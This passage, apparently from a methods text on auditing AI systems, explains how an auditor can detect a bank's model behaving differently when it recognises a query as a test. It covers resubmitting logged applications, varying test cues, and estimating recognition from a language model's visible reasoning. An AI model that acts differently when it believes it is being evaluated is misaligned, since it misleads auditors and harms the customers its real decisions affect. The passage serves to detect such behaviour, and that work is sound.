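Suppose the auditor resubmits 100 applications to the bank that ignores postcodes in tests. On average, 30 come from low earners in A, whom the bank approved the first time, and it now refuses 24 of them. The other 70 decisions stay the same, because both rules give those people the same result. An auditor who resubmitted only high earners' applications would see no difference and wrongly conclude that the bank treats tests like real applications. The sample should therefore include people whose decisions depend on the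 feature under study.

Some mismatches have innocent explanations. The bank may have updated its model, or a language model may pick at random among several answers. Sending each application several times gives an idea of how much variation to expect, although the variation would also increase if the system recognized only some of the submissions as tests.

The comparison can't directly check an edited application that no customer sent, and testing such edits is the main reason to use queries. The auditor can instead compare the size of an effect in the log with its size in the audit. Among low earners in the log, the bank approved everyone in A and nobody elsewhere, a difference of 100 percentage points, while the audit would show a difference of only 20. Hidden confounders could explain such a discrepancy, since the log's inputs were not random, but they could not explain why resubmitted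 applications got different decisions.

Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a related procedure for cases without a suitable log. The auditor repeats the test in a setting that resembles ordinary use, with the same model version and scoring rule, and measures the difference in results. They recommend trying several such settings, because a deployed model may have many ordinary uses. If nobody can construct a believable setting, they would leave the claim about real use undetermined.

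### Varying the cues of testing

The auditor can deliberately vary the cues that an application is a test, instead of trying to remove them all. In the simplest design, the auditor submits four versions of each application, pairing postcode A or a postcode elsewhere with strong or weak cues. A strong cue might be a line that describes the application as an example. If the effect of the postcode depends on the strength of the cue, the auditor has evidence that the system treats apparent tests differently.

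Suppose the bank's system recognises 80% of queries with strong cues as tests, and 40% of those with weak cues. The postcode's effect is 10 points in the first group and 30 in the second. Detecting this difference takes about 700 queries for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level. Lowering recognition by 40 points raised the effect by 20, so lowering recognition by another 40, to zero, should raise the effect to its true value of 50.

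In general, the same comparison recovers the change in behaviour for any given inputs:

f₁(x) − f₀(x) = (rate with strong cues − rate with weak cues) / (recognition with strong cues − recognition with weak cues)

This requires an estimate of how often the system recognises a test, which the auditor may get from a language model's visible reasoning. The result is still correct if the estimate is too low by the same proportion in both groups. If the model mentions only half of the tests it recognises, the auditor measures 40% and 20% instead of 80% and 40%, and the line still reaches 50 points at zero recognition. If the estimate is instead 20 percentage points too low in each group, the auditor measures 60% and 20%, and the line reaches only 40 points.

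Many systems return only a decision. The auditor then can't draw the line, but can still report that the effect grew as the cues became weaker.

The calculation also assumes that a cue affects the decision only by making the query look like a test. A line that describes an application as an example could make a model less careful for other reasons. As with names, the remedy is to use several cues with different side effects. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) describes a suitable design for studying internal signals, in which researchers placed exactly the same task in several test framings and several ordinary ones. The models' ranking changed with the framing, and averaging over more framings could correct this, but adding more tasks could not.

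Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest removing cues one at a time to find out which matter. They acknowledge that this can miss cues that work only in combination. If either an invented employer or an odd layout is enough to reveal a test, removing one of them changes nothing. Including versions with both cues, each cue alone, and neither cue would show the pattern.

If the cues make no difference, the system may treat tests like everything else, or it may recognise the strong and weak versions equally often from some other clue. If the bank's system recognised 80% of the tests in both groups, its postcode effect would be 10 points in each, and the auditor would see no sign of a problem. The auditor could distinguish the two explanations by resubmitting recorded applications, because the bank would refuse low earners from A whom it had approved when they applied as customers.
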